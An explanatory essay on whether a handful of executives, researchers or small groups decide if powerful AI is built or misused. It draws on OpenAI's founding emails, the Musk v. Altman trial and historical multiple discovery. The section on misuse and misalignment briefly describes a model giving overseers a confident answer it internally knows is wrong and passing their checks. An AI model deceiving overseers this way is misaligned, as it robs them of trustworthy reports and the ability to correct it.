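# Whether a few people can cause powerful AI to be built or misused, and how the answer shapes views of AI risk

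## What the claim means

Many people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) worry in particular that a small number of companies make the most capable systems. Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the social effects of technology, said on a podcast that "basically six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". A Daily Maverick columnist quoted the remark in February 2026. The same month, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, objected to leaving AI to "the whims of a few billionaires". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and is presumably one of Harris's six, has voiced a version of the same concern, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*.

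The complaint combines the claim that a few people can build powerful AI with the claim that a few people can misuse it once it exists. Powerful AI here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most mental work, including research, strategy and programming. Either claim could be true without the other. If one very careful company held the only powerful system and let nobody use its dangerous abilities, the first claim would be true but the second might not be. If fifty companies could build such a system and one of them published it for anyone to download, a few people would not control whether it was built, but a handful of people who downloaded it might still do enormous damage.

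Harris separates the dangers when he has more time. Talking to Nate Hagens on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he listed power concentration, misuse and loss of control as different risks. He also described the few as "five or six AI companies" instead of six people. That change matters a lot in an argument about who could stop AI, because a company and the person who runs it have different powers.

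### What it takes to build a leading model

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training is the process of finding good ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that experts from more than 30 countries advised on, describes the stages of training.

Developers first gather and clean data, mostly text and images from the internet. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce each error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. People in the field call the chips and their running time "compute". Pre-training produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is unrefined. In post-training, staff improve it with worked examples and a reward signal, which may come from human ratings or,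 in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Finally, engineers connect the model to a chat window, web search, filters and other software, and release the product.

A leading project, meaning a company or state effort at or near the best existing level, needs research ideas, data, compute, staff and money. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Catching up can be much cheaper with distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model, sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. But someone must first build the teacher, so distillation helps followers catch up and does not, by itself, raise the best existing level.

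Once training is over, the weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Most of the best-known American systems are closed, meaning that the company keeps the weights on its own machines and customers send requests over the internet. The company can therefore watch for abuse, refuse requests and fix faults for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. Anyone can then download, run and modify it, and a user with some skill can train away the safeguards. The release can't be undone, because hosting sites can delete their own copies, which stops casual users, but not the copies people have already saved. Most of the major Chinese AI companies release open-weight models, TechRadar notes; OpenAI has released two recent ones and Anthropic none. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead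 of the best open ones.

Developers who release a model's weights usually keep the training data and training code. Someone who downloads the weights can use and alter the model but does not learn how to build the next one. This limits the ability of a few people to build powerful AI, but does little to stop them from misusing it.

### Four meanings of "a few"

"A few people" most commonly means a few companies. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, named Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as the key players. These firms can afford the compute and the staff. But all six are American, and there are probably more than six such companies, because the list leaves out DeepSeek and Alibaba, Chinese developers whose open-weight models Bengio and colleagues describe as comparable to leading closed ones.

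Harris's six people are executives, and an executive may not be able to do everything the company can. OpenAI can train a leading model, but it does not follow that Altman can have one trained against the wishes of OpenAI's board. The Economist's *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* calls it unnerving that five men hold so much power, then compares them with the tycoons of 11 earlier waves of American technology by company size, personal wealth and degree of control. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google all rank in the bottom half. Altman's board can remove him, Amodei owns only a small stake in Anthropic, and Hassabis is not the most senior person at his own company. Henry Ford, who ranks first, belonged to a family that owned the whole firm. The comparison is rough, since part of the score is the journalists' own judgement and AI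 may be years from its peak, but it does show that people said to control a company can have very different degrees of power over it.

Other people have specialist researchers in mind. The entrepreneur Naveen Rao, whom Stephen Pimentel quotes in The Blaze's *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future. What do they want?*, thinks that "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the expertise to train the most advanced models. In *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*, Ma (2025) reports Altman saying that companies are betting on a "medium-sized handful of people" to find the remaining ideas, but that tens or hundreds of thousands of people are probably capable of the work. The two men may not disagree, because Rao is counting people who already have the skill, while Altman is counting people who could do the job if somebody found and hired them. Which count matters depends on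 how much time the rest of the world would have to train replacements.

Specialists know things that most executives don't, but they cannot do what companies do. A researcher who resigns still knows how to train a leading model but no longer has the compute and data to do it. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) reports that famous researchers who left to start their own firms raised billions from investors but still had less compute and data than Google, Microsoft and Meta. Some people who aren't famous also have influence, and not all of them are researchers. Newmoney's *Οι αφανείς ισχυροί της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* describes a list of 26 such people that New York Magazine and the publication Transformer drew up in 2026. It includes engineers, analysts, investors and a man whose job is to win over celebrities.

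In the last meaning, "a few people" are any small group anywhere, such as three people in a flat with a downloaded model. They could not pay for a leading model of their own, but they could strip the safeguards from somebody else's. Each harmful act takes only a few people, but there may be millions of such groups, too many to list by name. This meaning is the reverse of the other three because the fear is that too many people have access, whereas someone who fears a few executives thinks that too few do.

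### Making it happen and being needed

A group is sufficient for an outcome if it can make the outcome happen, and necessary if the outcome would not happen without it. Suppose six companies can each build powerful AI. Each is sufficient, but none is necessary, because if one gives up, the other five can still build it. The six together are necessary only if no seventh company is ready to replace them.

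"Six people decide" can therefore be true in one sense and false in another. It may be true that six executives, with their staff and their investors' money, can bring about powerful AI, and that nobody else gets a vote. That is enough for Harris's complaint about consent. But to decide whether the world gets powerful AI, they would also need the power to prevent it. If all six resigned tomorrow, their companies would still have the same chips and researchers. Their successors might carry on, and if they did not, a competitor might.

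Leading AI development is easily confused with being necessary to it. In 2019 the futurist Amy Webb wrote, in Fast Company's *How can we design AI for the best long-term interests of humanity?*, that nine companies already controlled the future of AI: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Apple, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the list. A few companies still lead, but some of the names have changed, which could not have happened if the companies on the 2019 list had been necessary. This is limited evidence, though, because the newcomers rose partly on money from companies on that list. The AI Now Institute points out that Microsoft backs OpenAI and that Amazon and Google back Anthropic.

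Powerful AI might eventually arrive without a particular company, but that company might still be needed for it to arrive by a given year or with a given amount of safety work done first. People who say that an executive "makes no difference" often mean only that powerful AI would arrive eventually anyway.

The power to start a project also differs from the power to stop one, because a single willing project with enough resources can start, while stopping requires every capable project to stop or someone to control them all, such as governments acting together. Even inside one company, the power to stop can be weaker in practice than it is formally. *Trusting AI is hard*, in The Brussels Times, recounts how OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and he returned in under a week with Microsoft's support. The board was trying to remove a chief executive, not halt training, so the episode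 is little evidence about whether a board could shut a project down. It does show that a board may be unable to enforce a legal right when a major investor opposes it.

Amodei has written about *creating* the ability to slow AI progress deliberately, so that safety research can catch up. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a November 2026 article in Obsolete by the journalist Garrison Lovely, cites the essay. Amodei would be unlikely to write of creating this ability if he already had it. He can presumably slow Anthropic, but he has no way to slow everyone else.

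### Misuse and misalignment

Harm from AI can start with people or with the system. Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system that works as they intend. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its makers and users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives an example of each. In the misuse example, a hacker gets a model's help to attack a power grid or a water system. In the misalignment example, a model gives its overseers a confident answer that it has internally represented as wrong, and the answer survives their checks.

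Their own definition of misuse is narrower, because it covers only what users do against the developer's wishes. This makes sense for a company planning its defences, but it leaves out harm done by the developer's own leaders, which is what some people fear most. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, instead separates systems that develop aims of their own from misuse by small actors, who might make biological or cyber weapons, and from misuse by large actors, who might build a totalitarian state.

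Large-scale misuse has usually needed many helpers, and helpers can refuse. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as an example of how many workers large projects have needed. If AI systems could do most of such work, "a few people", whether company leaders or officials, could do what only large organisations can do now, without having to persuade a workforce that the goal was acceptable.

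Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a bad user as well. They also think that AI could in principle be aligned without raising this risk.

Some harms fit neither description. Shah and colleagues use the term "structural risks" for harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's design.

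### Six views

Three views concern who brings powerful AI about:

1. A few identifiable people, above all the heads of the leading companies, decide whether anyone builds it; Lovely writes in Obsolete that Amodei, "more than perhaps anyone else", has made that decision for the rest of us.
2. Someone will build it anyway, because others stand ready to do the work of any person or company that stops.
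3. A tiny team could build it, without the staff and budget of today's leading projects.

Three more concern who could do great harm with it:

4. Anyone with access is a danger, since one person or a small group could use a capable model to cause deaths or damage on a scale that once took a state.
5. The people in charge of the best systems are the danger, because they could use those systems to seize power and keep it.
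6. No small group need be at fault, since the harm could come from misaligned AI systems or from competition among people who each behave reasonably.

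## The view that a few people decide whether powerful AI is built

People who think that a handful of executives are deciding humanity's future rarely set the argument out in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. Progress at the top of AI comes from a few leading projects.
2. A few people direct those projects.
3. Those people had real choices about whether to build, how fast and on what terms.
4. If they had chosen differently, AI would have taken a different course.

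They conclude that a few people decide whether anyone builds powerful AI.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because people can change the course of AI even if it would have been built without them. The argument needs a stronger version of premise 4, that nobody else would have done the work if these people had refused. Most people who hold the view argue for the weaker version and sometimes talk as if they had shown the stronger one.

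### Who holds the view

The people who argue this way disagree about what the danger is. In 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then an executive at Meta, wrote on X that AI is not a natural phenomenon beyond human control and that it progresses "because of individual people that you and I know". Tangermann reported in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* that LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would let a few companies control the industry. LeCun was worried about that control, not about extinction, and he wanted AI systems to be open source. This remedy suited Meta, which was publishing the weights of its own models at the time. Open source would also make the first premise less true, because more people could work on systems close to the best.

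Harris fears nearly everything that LeCun dismissed. In the remark that Daily Maverick quoted, he complained that six people were deciding for everyone else. He added that the heads of the top companies privately put the chance of utopia at 80% and the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 20%, and are willing to take the bet. This is Harris's account of what unnamed people believe, so it is weak evidence about the odds. But his complaint does not depend on the exact figure, because even a much smaller chance of killing everyone would be something to ask people about.

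On his podcast, Your Undivided Attention, Harris argues that AI is not inevitable, because the laws of physics obviously wouldn't produce it if nobody on earth wanted it. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, makes a similar point on a Carnegie Council podcast, where she argues that technology reflects deliberate human decisions. They are both right that AI depends on people, but it doesn't follow that it depends on just six of them.

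Harris himself sometimes describes these few people as having little freedom. He told The Great Simplification that in January 2023 people inside the AI companies phoned him to say their race was out of control and to ask him to alert Washington and the public. Those callers evidently did not think their own employers could simply stop. The "different choice" Harris wants is also one for countries, which would agree on limits that none would cross.

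Lovely's 2025 Guardian essay, *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course*, makes the most careful case that people could choose otherwise. It starts from Altman's 2019 remark that technology happens because it is possible. Lovely replies that it happens because people make it happen, and gives examples of people who held back. Biologists banned and then regulated experiments on recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Nobody has cloned a human being, although this has been technically possible for over a decade. Governments abandoned most of the roughly three dozen nuclear weapons programmes they started.

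Most of these examples involve governments or whole professions, so they are better evidence that humanity can refuse a technology than that a few people can. The Manhattan Project supports the view better. Lovely quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who thinks that if the United States had not built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, it is unclear when, or even whether, anyone would have. The Americans also built it partly because they wrongly believed that Germany was ahead. Lovely also cites GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Enough computing power to train it had existed for more than a decade, he writes, but people did not know that it was worth doing. If he is right, a few people's judgement can move a technology's arrival by years, but this only works once, because after GPT-2 everyone knew that training such a model was worthwhile.

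Lovely says that it matters a great deal whether powerful AI takes five, 20 or 100 years to build, and that we have more control over the date than enthusiasts admit. He does not claim that humanity will never build it. He has since expanded the argument into a book, *Obsolete*, which Jacobin reviewed in *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026).

Amodei, whom Lovely holds more responsible than perhaps anyone else, has accepted part of this view. In February 2026 the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath told him on a podcast that he was probably the most relevant person in the world. According to the transcript from The Singju Post (2026), Amodei first named others who matter, such as chipmakers, rival developers, governments and civil society. He then said that there is "a certain randomness to how a few people end up leading these companies", and that he was at least somewhat uncomfortable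 with power concentrating "almost by accident".

Amodei is admitting that he is one of only a few people in charge, but this does not support the claim that those few decide whether powerful AI exists. If luck put him in charge, then with different luck somebody else would be running a leading company, and the world might have much the same technology. The randomness he describes concerns who leads, and it leaves open whether anyone had to lead at all.

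### How a handful of people started OpenAI

OpenAI's founding is the best-documented test of the argument. Elon Musk, who co-founded the company in 2015 and left its board in 2018, sued it in 2024, and the case made hundreds of private messages public. Musk testified that the founding went back to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" (Fortune, 2026). But the emails are mostly about Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google had bought. Musk was afraid that Hassabis would end up in control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly the same as powerful AI.

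*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces an email that Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation.

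By late June Altman planned to start the laboratory with seven to ten people. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman. Altman also planned to release a letter about regulation once the laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed to all of it.

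*All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, by the journalist Hayden Field for The Verge, lists the trial exhibits. According to Field, Musk wanted in November 2015 to call the laboratory "Freemind", to contrast it with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". OpenAI launched on 11 December, less than seven months after Altman's first email. That morning Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to everyone on the team, and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

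OpenAI's founders said publicly that they would spread AI technology as widely as possible. Three weeks after the launch, someone whose name is redacted in the court record wrote to Musk to warn that publishing everything could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, answered that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from it. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later. The exchange is a clear example of a few people settling a question that affects everybody.

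### The quarrel over who would control it

The founders' ideas about what they needed changed quickly. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that big clusters of computers mattered less. By July 2017 he wrote that history suggested that, with enough hardware for the experiments, "the right algorithms will be found". OpenAI (2024) published both emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a post written to answer Musk's lawsuit. In the later email Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 graphics chips, compared with OpenAI's 600.

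If Sutskever's later view was right, individual researchers are easier to replace than the founders had assumed, and whoever can pay for the hardware matters more. OpenAI's leaders decided they needed billions of dollars, far more than they expected to raise from donations, and began negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company.

Musk wanted to be chief executive, with a majority of the shares and the right to appoint four directors, while Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, would fill three seats between them. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly, and he described a board of 12 to 16 people on which he would have about a quarter of the influence. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between the two sides, reported in August that Brockman and Sutskever had one non-negotiable demand, an ironclad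 agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI.

On 20 September 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a letter that he and Brockman had signed. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want this, they wrote, but his conduct in the negotiation suggested otherwise. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also questioned why Altman cared so much about being chief executive. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying.

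Musk had apparently reassured the others that they could always leave. In the letter, Sutskever and Brockman disagreed, because the company would be "much more important than any individual" once it was on track to build AGI. In other words, they thought a founder's leaving would soon make very little difference.

Musk's own departure from OpenAI tested this view. In January 2018 he told the others that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google, and he proposed folding it into Tesla, his car company. They refused, and he left the board in February. That December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering at 0%, "not 1%", and wrote that humanity's future was in the hands of Hassabis. OpenAI had lost its largest early backer, but it found another in Microsoft and released ChatGPT less than four years after Musk's prediction.

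Around the time Musk left, Zilis urged him to slow down his rival Hassabis. She wrote that she could see no other action that was clearly good for the world, and that she thought Musk underestimated his own influence. Musk replied, "I doubt I could do so in a meaningful way," even though he was one of the richest people in the world, knew Hassabis, and thought that the future of the species was at stake.

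### What the trial settled

The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Altman told the jury OpenAI was started partly because no one person should control AGI, however good their intentions. He also said he had asked what would happen to Musk's control of OpenAI after Musk died. In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman recalls being told that perhaps it should pass to Musk's children.

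On 18 May the nine jurors found, after about two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, pointed out that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. The verdict is therefore no evidence about which founder was telling the truth. Nobody had asked the court whether a few people control the arrival of powerful AI, and the useful evidence is in the documents.

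Some of those documents deserve more trust than others. Altman testified in 2026, when presenting Musk as a would-be monarch helped his case. OpenAI had the same motive when it chose which emails to include in its post. The emails were written before the lawsuit, but their writers wanted things from one another. When Altman told Musk that AI was unstoppable and that Google should not be first, he was trying to recruit a rich man who already feared Google.

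Musk's fear looks sincere, because he expressed it to people he was not trying to win over. In December 2016 he complained to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up. The others' motives were more mixed. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* quotes a note from August 2017, apparently by Brockman, that includes the line "What will take me to $1B?" After the trial, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Axios that the whole thing was about power (*In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*). That may be too sweeping, since Brockman and Sutskever risked losing their main funder to keep one man from having control. But it is reasonable to be a little skeptical when people who stand to make a billion dollars say that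 a rival left them no choice.

### Which reading the documents support

The documents strongly support the claim that a handful of people can create a leading project. Altman had the idea, Musk gave $38 million in the early years, and Sutskever and Brockman built the team. If two or three of them had said no in 2015, OpenAI probably would not have been founded, or at least not in the form it took.

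The founders also had real choices. Altman could have put the letter about regulation before the laboratory. Musk could have used his money and fame to campaign for limits. Nothing in the emails suggests that they examined these alternatives closely. They assumed that someone would build AGI and moved on to who that would be.

Their choices probably affected timing too. Amodei, who led research at OpenAI for several years, told Kamath that around 2019 he and a few colleagues were persuading its leadership that models would keep improving if the company used more data and compute. Many people inside and outside OpenAI did not believe this at the time. Amodei's account flatters him, but it fits Lovely's point about GPT-2, because in both accounts a small group saw that something was worth doing and did it before others would have.

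It is much harder to show that a few people decided *whether* powerful AI would be built. OpenAI's founders acted because they expected a rival to build it if they did not. That expectation could have been wrong, as was the fear of a German bomb that drove the Manhattan Project, and Musk was badly wrong about how far ahead Google was. But DeepMind, unlike the German bomb project, was a serious effort, and its owner, Google, was rich and had far more chips. If OpenAI had never existed, Google would still have had the people and the money to carry on, perhaps more slowly. The most important unknown is how much more slowly, and the emails cannot show that.

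OpenAI was founded to keep Google from winning. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a researcher whom Musk had hired away from OpenAI, warned that OpenAI might be making things worse if it could not seriously compete with Google and kept publishing its research, because Google could easily copy any advance and use it at scale.

OpenAI also led to more competitors. Amodei and several colleagues left because they were not convinced that the company was serious about doing things the right way, and founded Anthropic. Musk founded xAI in 2023. Each time, people who distrusted the existing leaders added another leading project. In 2015, somebody who wanted to prevent powerful AI might have got a long way by persuading Google, though Facebook had a laboratory as well. By 2026, persuading Google would be far from enough. The view that a few people decide is therefore further from the truth now than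 when OpenAI began, partly because OpenAI's founders acted as if it were already false. Harris has this kind of effect in mind when he compares the belief in inevitability to casting a spell.

On balance, the documents support a limited version of the view. A few people decided to create OpenAI, and they probably brought powerful AI closer and made the race to build it more crowded. The documents do not show that these people could have prevented powerful AI from being built. The founders thought they couldn't, and their view was much closer to the rival one, that someone will build it anyway.

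### Persuading, binding and regulating the few

If a few people do decide, the natural remedy is to influence those people. Persuasion is the easiest way, but OpenAI's history suggests that warning them of the danger may not be enough. Altman and Musk already believed that AI could be dangerous, and they responded by starting another laboratory. Telling a leader that the technology might kill everyone does little good if the leader replies that someone worse will build it. To change what leaders do, a campaigner would have to persuade several of them at once, or give each of them good reason to think that the others will stop too.

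Another approach is to restrain these few people with rules about who controls the company. OpenAI's founders tried this from the start. Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that could compromise the safety of humanity, and in 2015 he described a safety board as a "second key". But such rules are weak if they are easy to change, and OpenAI later restructured so that its non-profit board no longer had sole control over the for-profit arm. Musk's lawsuit centered on how far a non-profit may change its structure after making commitments to donors and the public, but the court never answered that question because the claims came too late. Anthropic has instead given the power to appoint most of its board to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Amodei calls this "some check" on any one person, which seems about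 right, though the trust has no authority over the leaders of other companies.

Regulation can reach several companies at once, and it is easier to design when there are few of them. SB 53, a California law that Amodei supported, requires developers to disclose the safety and security tests they have run, and it exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei says it applies to Anthropic and three or four others. Lovely goes further, suggesting that governments could make cloud providers halt training runs that break the rules, with a threshold high enough to affect only developers who can spend more than $100 million on a single run.

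LeCun's old accusation also applies here, because the companies that such laws cover also have the best lobbyists. Kamath put a version of it to Amodei, who answered that the rules he supports constrain his own company and exempt small ones. That answer reasonably addresses the worry about start-ups, but not the worry that a few executives will have a large say in the rules meant to restrain them.

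A law also binds only companies under the government that passed it, so if one government makes a company stop, a foreign company may take its place. Lovely accepts this and therefore wants treaties that would share the benefits of the best systems and prevent companies from scaling up systems they don't understand. Many more than six heads of government and legislators would have to agree to such treaties.

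## The view that powerful AI will be built anyway

In his 2015 email to Musk, Altman wrote that humanity almost definitely could not be stopped from developing AI, but he didn't explain why. Ten years later, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, made the case in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They think humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers may delay the water but can't keep it from reaching the valley floor.

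This is a strong form of technological determinism, the idea that technology follows a course of its own and that people's choices do little to change it. For a person or company deciding whether to build powerful AI, it leads to the replaceability argument:

1. Other people have what they need to build powerful AI, or soon will.
2. The rewards are so large that some of them will want to build it.
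3. So if one person or company stops, somebody else will do the same work.
4. Stopping therefore changes who builds powerful AI, but not whether anyone does.

Replaceability comes in degrees. A successor might finish the same work a month later or ten years later, and might be more careful or less.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that the only real choice is whether to speed up automation themselves or wait for others to start it. They would rather speed it up, because they expect it to bring medical cures and enormous wealth. They end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for a job automating the economy, so they have an obvious motive to believe that automation will happen anyway, but they might still be right.

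### Inventions that several people made at once

Nobody could have invented the telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. An article in Asterisk describes a "tech tree" of more than 1,550 technologies, nearly all of which developed from earlier ones, sometimes in unexpected ways. For example, Samuel Colt's revolver inspired an astronomer's camera in 1874. That camera inspired another, which probably influenced Edison's movie camera. But a prerequisite only sets the earliest possible date for an invention. People were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338.

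Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions usually appear soon after they become possible. Much of their evidence is multiple discovery, in which several people independently make the same invention at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to extract aluminium from its oxide with an electric current, without knowing of each other's work. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing an almost identical design the same day. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937.

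Sociologists made this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any single inventor. By 1961 another sociologist, Robert Merton, had found 261 examples. He also noticed that scholars had been independently discovering multiple discovery since the early 19th century, according to Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*

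Merton thought the discoveries that needed a special explanation were those made only once. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post about Merton's work, gives one of his examples, the scientist Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again. This is better evidence than two rival patent filings because it comes close to showing what would have happened without the discoverer.

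In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Barnett and colleagues discuss tools at length but say very little about attention, which seems to have mattered a great deal in AI.

Their AI example is GPT-4. They infer from the revenue of Nvidia, the chipmaker, that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. That two-year gap is much shorter than the decade or more that Lovely describes for GPT-2, presumably because by 2020 several companies knew that large language models were worth the money. But the replaceability argument depends on how long the next company would have taken if OpenAI had closed in 2019.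 The GPT-4 dates don't show that, because they cover only one company.

### What the lists leave out

A list of multiple discoveries shows that several people can have the same idea at once, but not how often this happens, because it omits everything that only one person discovered. It also omits whatever people could have invented but didn't, and more research would not fill that gap because those inventions left no record.

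In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly describes how the psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists of discoveries into 1,546 cases and counted how many had two discoverers, three discoverers and so on. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, a pattern typical of rare chance events. Kelly takes this as a sign that individual discoverers are replaceable. But a Poisson distribution also includes cases with no discoverer, so the pattern he uses to argue for inevitability would also imply many missed discoveries. If possible discoveries have λ discoverers on average, the share with exactly k discoverers is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!. With an average of one, chosen only as an illustration, 37% of possible discoveries have one discoverer, 26% have two or more, and 37% have none.

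Other researchers have tried to measure the rate directly, and Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, collected their results in *How common is independent discovery?* In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had beaten them to the result they were working on. Assuming that people were halfway through their projects on average, Clancy puts the risk of being beaten at about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where scientists deposit nearly every protein model in one database before publication, more than one team worked independently on 2.9% of proteins. For American patents the figure was about 0.02%.

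Replaceability depends on whether somebody would *eventually* have the idea, so even low yearly rates like these can add up. If the chance that another person publishes it is p in any year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is (1 − p)²⁰. With p at 2% to 3%, that chance is between 54% and 67%, so most ordinary papers would probably have no replacement for two decades. With p at 10%, which Clancy suggests as a possible figure for important work, it falls to 12%.

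The calculation assumes that p stays the same from year to year. This is hard to check, because researchers stop looking for a result once somebody has published it. Wars provide a rough test by cutting scientists off from each other. After the First World War began, scientists cited work from the enemy side far less, and Clancy reports that the two sides' topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended. Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different specialities during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might help. When he could finally ask a Soviet mathematician, he learned that people in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems.

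More people do seem to work independently on important inventions. Potter searched about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970 for other people who had described a workable version, seriously tried to build one, or succeeded. He found at least one such effort for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72. His count involved many judgement calls, particularly about whether one inventor had copied another. Thomas Hancock, for example, worked out how to vulcanise rubber only after he got a sample of Charles Goodyear's. And since Potter's list includes only inventions that were made, we can't tell from it how many equally good ones people missed.

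Clancy concludes that the main lines of human knowledge are robust, but the details are not. The most fragile discoveries are the ones whose importance people see only afterwards, because few researchers are looking for them. Training ever larger language models may have been a discovery of this kind in 2018, but it certainly isn't now. Powerful AI is a very well-known goal, and several rich companies are trying to build it, so the case that it is inevitable is much stronger than when OpenAI's founders first relied on it.

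### Societies that never met

Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached the New World in 1519, he met people whose civilisation had evolved apart from his own for more than 10,000 years. Yet both the Aztecs and the Spanish had irrigation, street grids, currency, dyed cotton, monumental stone buildings, a monarch, a nobility and a tax bureaucracy. Barnett and colleagues take this as evidence that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

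Luke Drago, whose start-up Workshop Labs builds AI meant to work for individual users, wrote a long reply called *Technocalvinism*. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. He argues that either these societies had some choice about which technologies to use, or the best technology doesn't always win.

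The similarities are real, but some are very broad. Two societies can both have "monumental stone architecture" and otherwise build very differently. The differences mattered too, since the Spanish had ships that could cross an ocean and the Aztecs did not. The comparison also doesn't show how soon a technology will be invented. Writing appeared in Mesoamerica more than 2,000 years after it appeared in Mesopotamia, so societies can independently invent the same technology at very different times.

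### Cloning, nuclear power and failed bans

People have held back some technologies. Barnett and colleagues argue that this can work if a substitute does the job about as well for nearly the same price, or if the technology's benefits are slow to arrive. They argue that it will fail if the technology gives whoever adopts it a large and quick advantage.

Nuclear power fits this account well. A country that gives up reactors can burn coal or gas instead, so we can learn little from its refusal about whether anyone could give up AI, which might improve almost every kind of work. Nuclear weapons fit less well than Barnett and colleagues suggest. They have no close substitute, yet most governments that started a weapons programme later abandoned it. Still, only one programme had to succeed for nuclear weapons to exist.

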